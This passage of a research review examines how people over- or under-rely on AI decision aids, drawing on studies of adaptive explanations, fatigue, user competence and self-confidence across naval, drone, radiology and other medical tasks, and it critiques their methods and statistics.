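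Explanations that appeared every time were less useful. Constant supporting explanations made doctors less accurate than no explanations did, perhaps because doctors lost faith in explanations after seeing many that defended wrong answers. This is encouraging for the idea of giving help only when the user needs it. However, no group got the same number of explanations at random moments, so some of the advantage of showing explanations only when needed may have come from showing fewer of them.

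Another weakness is that the main comparisons cover only moments of low or high trust. The explanations could change how much participants trusted the AI, so the moments included may have differed between groups. Results across all disagreements also mostly favoured the adaptive explanations, but Srinivasan and Thomason did not test those differences for significance.

Making participants wait ten seconds before answering at moments of high trust also reduced over-reliance, although they got no new information. Like a cue, the pause prompts users to think without telling them what to decide. Showing an "AI is thinking" message at moments of low trust did not reduce under-reliance.

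A working aid could not collect a trust rating after every decision, so the researchers tested five methods of inferring trust from the record of each session, using information such as how often the AI had recently been right. The best correlation between inferred and reported trust in new sessions was 0.51. No method scored above 0.5 on the F1 measure for detecting moments of high or low trust. F1 combines the share of detections that are right with the share of real cases detected. An aid would score 0.5 if half of the moments it flagged were wrong and it missed half of the real ones, so it would often give counter-explanations to people who already doubted it.

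High trust is closer to complacency than to inattention. Someone who trusts an AI highly may check it less, but we can't tell from her trust rating whether she is looking at the right ship. Unlike these participants, a naval operator would rarely learn the correct answer after each decision, so her trust might change more slowly and be even harder to infer.

### Whether long experiments cause over-reliance

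Many of these experiments require dozens of similar decisions in a row, which could make participants careless. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023), Zhang, Tong and colleagues tested whether this makes over-reliance look more common than it is. The 47 participants read 50 short biographies and chose each person's profession with the help of an AI that was right 80% of the time. Every block of five biographies contained one wrong prediction, so the researchers could track how over-reliance changed during the experiment.

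Among participants who did all 50 biographies in one session, the share who agreed with the wrong prediction rose from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the last, according to the researchers' fitted trend. These participants also spent less time on each biography as they went on.

If tiredness caused the increase, breaks should have prevented it. The other participants did ten sessions of five biographies, at least an hour apart, but they did not clearly over-rely less. Over the ten sessions, over-reliance fell slightly among those who saw no explanations and rose among those who saw them. Participants complained about the number of sessions, so the breaks may not have made the task less tedious. Zhang and colleagues therefore do not settle on a cause, and note that people may simply come to trust an AI more as they use it.

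Among participants without explanations, agreement with the AI's predictions rose by about 11 percentage points over the series. Since only one prediction in five was wrong, most of this extra agreement must have been with correct predictions. So participants probably became more accurate overall, even though they became worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) provides some evidence against Zhang and colleagues. It found that each person's rate of over-reliance stayed stable throughout the study. But participants worked under time pressure, which may have led some of them to take shortcuts from the beginning.

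If long sessions increase over-reliance equally in every group, they exaggerate the problem but do not bias the comparison between constant and selective advice. The increase may be larger with constant advice, though, because someone who gets an answer every time has more opportunity to stop thinking. Researchers could check by comparing over-reliance in the first and last trials of each group. The objection also applies more to a doctor who consults an AI twice a day than to a naval operator at the end of a long watch, who may have much in common with a participant on her fiftieth biography.

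## How the user's competence changes the effect

Like fatigue, skill can change what help a user needs from an aid. Weaker users lapse more often, so an aid can help them more, and withholding signals from them is riskier. Stronger users already have most of the information an aid could provide, so needless signals burden them more. They are also better at judging when a signal is wrong. They should therefore prefer a conservative aid. In the earlier arithmetic, the case for a conservative aid was likewise much stronger for a user who attends to 95 events than for one who attends to 50.

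These arguments lead to opposite predictions about who gains most from an aid that adapts to its user, and van Maanen and colleagues have made both. In the naval experiment, they expected good performers to gain most, because their actions would agree with the aid's model of the task. In the drone-footage experiment, they expected competent people to gain least, because the system would rarely need to intervene and these people would pay it less attention when it did.

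Competence includes judgement as well as attention. A conservative aid does not respond to misjudgements, so poor judgement is a separate reason to give weaker users a liberal aid.

### Advice on whom to rely on

In the drone experiment by van Maanen, Wisse and colleagues, 18 people worked in pairs at separate computers. They watched simulated footage from two drones and classified 98 areas as places to attack, help or leave alone. Tanks and rebels counted towards attacking, and civilians and cars towards helping. For each area, the two participants and a decision aid each proposed an answer. Each participant then saw all three answers, chose whose to follow and learned the correct one. The aid was right about 80% of the time in the easier half of the task and 70% in the harder half.

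Every participant did the task both without further support and with two systems that tried to correct misplaced trust. Both systems estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the participant trusted herself, her partner and the aid, and how much a rational observer would trust each of them.

The advisory system showed an arrow when the two estimates for any source differed by more than 0.08, telling her to rely on that source more or less. It otherwise showed nothing, so it resembled a conservative aid with trust in place of attention. (The published formula points the arrows the wrong way, telling people who over-trust a source to rely on it more. This is probably a misprint.)

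The takeover system added up the three differences. If the total was 0.20 or less, the participant decided whom to follow. Between 0.20 and 0.25, her choice counted only if she confirmed it in time. Above 0.25, the system decided for her.

The penalty was one point for confusing "attack" with "help" and half a point for smaller mistakes. The score was 1 minus the average penalty, so it measured accuracy and not over-reliance.

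| | No support | Arrows | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.872 | 0.894 | 0.870 |
| Standard deviation | 0.068 | 0.045 | 0.053 |
| Median satisfaction (1 to 5) | – | 3 | 2 |

The scores did not differ significantly (F(2,24) = 2.02, p = .15), and the degrees of freedom suggest the analysis covered only 13 or 14 of the 18 participants. Participants were significantly less satisfied with the takeover system than with the arrows (p = .02). The researchers report that the system was not significantly better than the participants at choosing whom to follow, which would explain why letting it choose did not help.

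Weaker performers seemed to gain much more than stronger ones. The correlation between a participant's unaided score and her gain was −0.76 with the arrows (p = .002) and −0.74 with the takeover system (p = .003).

These correlations are much less convincing than they look, because the unaided score is part of both the measure of competence and the gain, which is the supported score minus the unaided one. Someone who is unlucky in the unaided trial will therefore look less competent, and will also seem to gain more when her luck returns to normal. Given the standard deviations in the table, the correlation for the arrows would be −0.83 even if people's scores in the two trials were unrelated.

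Scores varied less with the arrows, which is better evidence that the arrows helped weaker people. But this evidence is weak, because a test of the difference, using the reported figures and assuming 14 participants, gives a p-value of about .12. The researchers could have kept luck in the competence measure from affecting the measured gain by measuring competence in an extra unaided trial that every participant did. They used that trial only to tune the trust models.

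The researchers also expected support to help more in the harder half of the task, where people should need it more, but found no significant difference (p = .52). The experiment therefore provides only weak evidence that support is more useful to people who need it more.

### Novices, experts and wrong advice

A study of radiologists provides clearer evidence that experience affects over-reliance. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The radiologists assigned each image to a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave readers reason to trust the system, but wrong for 12 of the next 40. The table combines the study's results with the group sizes and experience levels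 that Diagnostic Imaging reported in *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Average experience with mammograms | Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 11 | 80% | 20% |
| 13 months | 11 | 81% | 25% |
| 130 months | 5 | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped mammogram readers somewhat when the system's suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced got fewer than half of these cases right. When the system suggested too high a category, the least experienced readers followed it significantly more often than either of the other groups.

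These figures measure accuracy. Nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so the figures may include mistakes that readers would have made anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds that the results cannot be applied directly to practice because the AI was simulated.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) includes the missing comparison. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, with and without AI. The table shows how often they rated a scan as unremarkable when the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there.

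| Readers | Without AI | With the AI's false finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 63% | 63% |

This measures over-reliance directly, and only the inexperienced readers changed their ratings significantly. Each percentage is based on 30 readings, apparently by three people, so one unusually trusting reader could have changed it substantially.

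The first column shows that, without AI, the three groups rated these scans as unremarkable about equally often. By that measure, they were equally competent on these cases and differed only in how they responded to the AI. A designer who judged competence by experience would have missed this.

### Experts can rely too little

In several studies, experts rely on AI advice too little. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) measured accuracy and reliance in tutoring decisions and found that novices followed the AI more than experienced tutors did. The novices accepted more of its bad advice but also more of its good advice, and they were more accurate overall. Making them more sceptical could have lowered their accuracy, unless they became sceptical mainly of the wrong suggestions.

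*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) reports a similar pattern in the diagnosis of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. After a correct AI suggestion, non-experts changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one more often than experts did. Experts more often changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one, even though the AI supported the right one (p = .042 for both differences). The changes in accuracy that the study measured show under-reliance among experts, who should have been well able to judge the advice.

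Expert quiz players also erred more often by ignoring help than by following bad advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), they missed 3.9% of their opportunities through under-reliance, while the AI misled them in 1.7%. The difference is small and may reflect how often the AI was right as much as how the players behaved.

Novices can rely on an aid both too much and too little, so a designer cannot always correct them by pushing in one direction. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, doctors and medical students diagnosed ear infections with suggestions that were right 86% of the time. The students, followed by the least experienced doctors, were the most likely both to follow wrong suggestions and to reject right ones. The most experienced doctors used the suggestions best and were the most accurate. The less experienced participants seem to have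 struggled mainly to tell good advice from bad, and giving them more or fewer signals would not fix that.

The aids in these studies all proposed an answer. Experts may respond differently to a cue, which gives them no diagnosis to reject. None of the studies compared a liberal policy with a conservative one.

### Competence is not self-confidence

Self-confidence, or how competent someone thinks she is, may matter more for reliance than competence itself, because people can only act on what they believe about their own ability. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the least experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment rated the AI's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at a median of two, which may help explain why they deferred to it.

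*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) studied people who overrate themselves. The 249 participants answered six multiple-choice logic questions alone, then again after seeing advice from an AI that was right on four of the six. They then estimated how many of their final answers were correct. The researchers grouped them by whether this estimate was too low, accurate or too high.

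| | Underestimated | Accurate | Overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Accepted right advice after a wrong first answer | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Kept a right first answer despite wrong advice | 67% | 41% | 27% |

He and colleagues found that people who overrated themselves followed the AI significantly less, and concluded that overestimating one's ability leads to under-reliance. Reported trust did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .318), so trust ratings again did not reflect a difference in behaviour.

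The bottom row calls for caution. Taken literally, it means that people who overrated themselves switched from a right answer to a wrong one 73% of the time, but from a wrong answer to a right one only 27% of the time, which would make them remarkably bad at judging advice. Many people probably had no case where they were right and the AI was wrong, and the analysis may have counted them as zero.

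A bigger problem is that the researchers scored self-assessment on the same six questions, after participants had seen the advice. Suppose two people would each get two questions right alone, and both expect to get four. One follows the AI every time and gets four right, so her self-assessment counts as accurate. The other ignores it and gets two right, so she counts as overestimating herself. Here under-reliance caused the measured overestimate, rather than the reverse. The researchers could have measured competence from everyone's first answers, which they had, but they would still have needed a separate estimate of how well people thought they had done alone.

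The same problem affects their test of a remedy. Half the participants took a four-question tutorial that showed them the correct answers and explained their mistakes. Their estimates of their own scores improved, with the average error falling from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Accuracy then rose from 46% to 51% among those who had overrated themselves, but this change was not significant. Among those who had underrated themselves, accuracy fell significantly, from 73% to 55%.

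He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial made underestimators overconfident or less willing to rely on the AI. But this group partly consisted of people who had been lucky on the first six questions, so their scores would probably have fallen anyway. A comparison with underestimators who had no tutorial would have shown how much of the drop the tutorial caused. In the whole sample, the tutorial had no significant effect on accuracy in the second set of questions (p = .122).

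The dissertation *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025) draws on this and later experiments to distinguish misjudging the AI's competence, which can cause over-reliance, from misjudging one's own, which can cause under-reliance. Two equally weak operators could therefore need opposite help, but an aid that adapted only to competence would treat them the same way. The timid one may follow every highlight on the naval screen, while the overconfident one may dismiss highlights that should have made her look again.

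A user's confidence in a particular decision also does not reliably show whether the aid is right. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians were right in 62.5% of cases when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. They were somewhat more confident with the AI than without it (p = .058), but their confidence did not vary with the AI's accuracy.

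### What a median split hides

In the naval experiment, the only result that favoured the conservative aid was that good performers trusted it more. This result came from dividing participants at the median. If skill is normally distributed, a median split loses about as much information as discarding 36% of the participants, which would reduce 38 people to about 24.

The groups are also unstable. If scores in two unaided trials correlate at 0.5, about a third of people will be above the median in one trial and below it in the other. Keeping the actual scores and averaging several unaided trials would deal with both problems.

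A median also compares participants only with each other. The better half of a group of students with five minutes' practice might all be novices compared with a naval officer, so a result for "good performers" in that experiment need not apply to experts. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), which examines how people respond to an AI that sometimes declines to give advice, has a related limit because it defines experts as people who see themselves as experts. This is a reasonable way to study confidence, but it cannot show how competence affects reliance.

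### When to set the policy by user

Choosing between a liberal and a conservative aid according to the user's competence makes sense only if novices do better with one and experts with the other, by enough to justify the effort of telling them apart. Competence can change how much an aid helps without changing which aid is better. Suppose a liberal aid raised novices' scores by six points and experts' by two, while a conservative aid raised them by four and one. Novices would gain more than experts from either aid, but everyone should still get the liberal one.

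No study has shown that a user's competence changes the effect of liberal or conservative cues. In the naval experiment, competence did not significantly change the aids' effect on performance. In the closest result, Swaroop and colleagues found that over-reliers did better with help matched to their type, but they grouped people by their tendency to accept wrong advice, not by skill.

An aid would also need a way to estimate the user's competence. Job titles and years of service are easy to record, but the aneurysm readers show that more experience does not always mean better unaided performance. If users rated themselves, overconfident novices would get the settings meant for experts.

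Users' performance with the aid is also a poor measure of their skill. When the suggestions were right, radiologists with five months' experience scored almost the same as those with more than ten years', so an aid that used only those cases would have rated them as equally skilled. The aid has to measure skill when people work without help or when its own advice is wrong, and it can seldom detect when its advice is wrong.

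That leaves tests with known answers, before the job or planted during it. They need to be fairly long. Suppose weak users get 70% of such cases right and strong users 85%, and the aid puts the dividing line roughly halfway between:

| Test cases | Weak users classed as strong | Strong users classed as weak |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24% | 17% |
| 100 | 5% | 2% |

If the aid underestimates a strong user's skill, it gives her needless signals, which she will notice and can complain about. Overestimating a weak user's skill is harder to detect, because the aid gives no signal about ships she is watching but misjudging, and she has no way of knowing that one is missing. If missed threats are costly, the aid should start with the liberal policy and change only after strong evidence of skill.

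People also improve with practice and get worse when they are tired or out of practice, so the estimate of their competence needs regular updating. Giving recent results more weight helps, but the estimate then relies on fewer results. An aid that inserts four test cases a day would need five days to collect 20 results and 25 days to collect 100. By then, a new operator's competence may have changed considerably.

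The aid can also overestimate the user's competence if it counts results that it helped to produce. If a novice does well because of the signals, the aid classes her as strong and withdraws some of them. Her performance then falls, the signals return, and the cycle starts again.

Each change of policy also changes what the aid's silence means. An operator who has spent months learning one policy could misread the other, so the aid would have to indicate when it switches.

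Letting users choose avoids some of this. *AI, Take the Wheel* recommends controls that vary with the topic and difficulty of a question, instead of a single on/off switch. This makes sense because a user's skill varies across tasks. An operator who may be quick to spot a ship speeding up but slow to notice one leaving its lane could ask for constant cues about lane departures only. But she has to know her weak spots to do this, and people who overrate themselves are likely to switch off the cues they most need.
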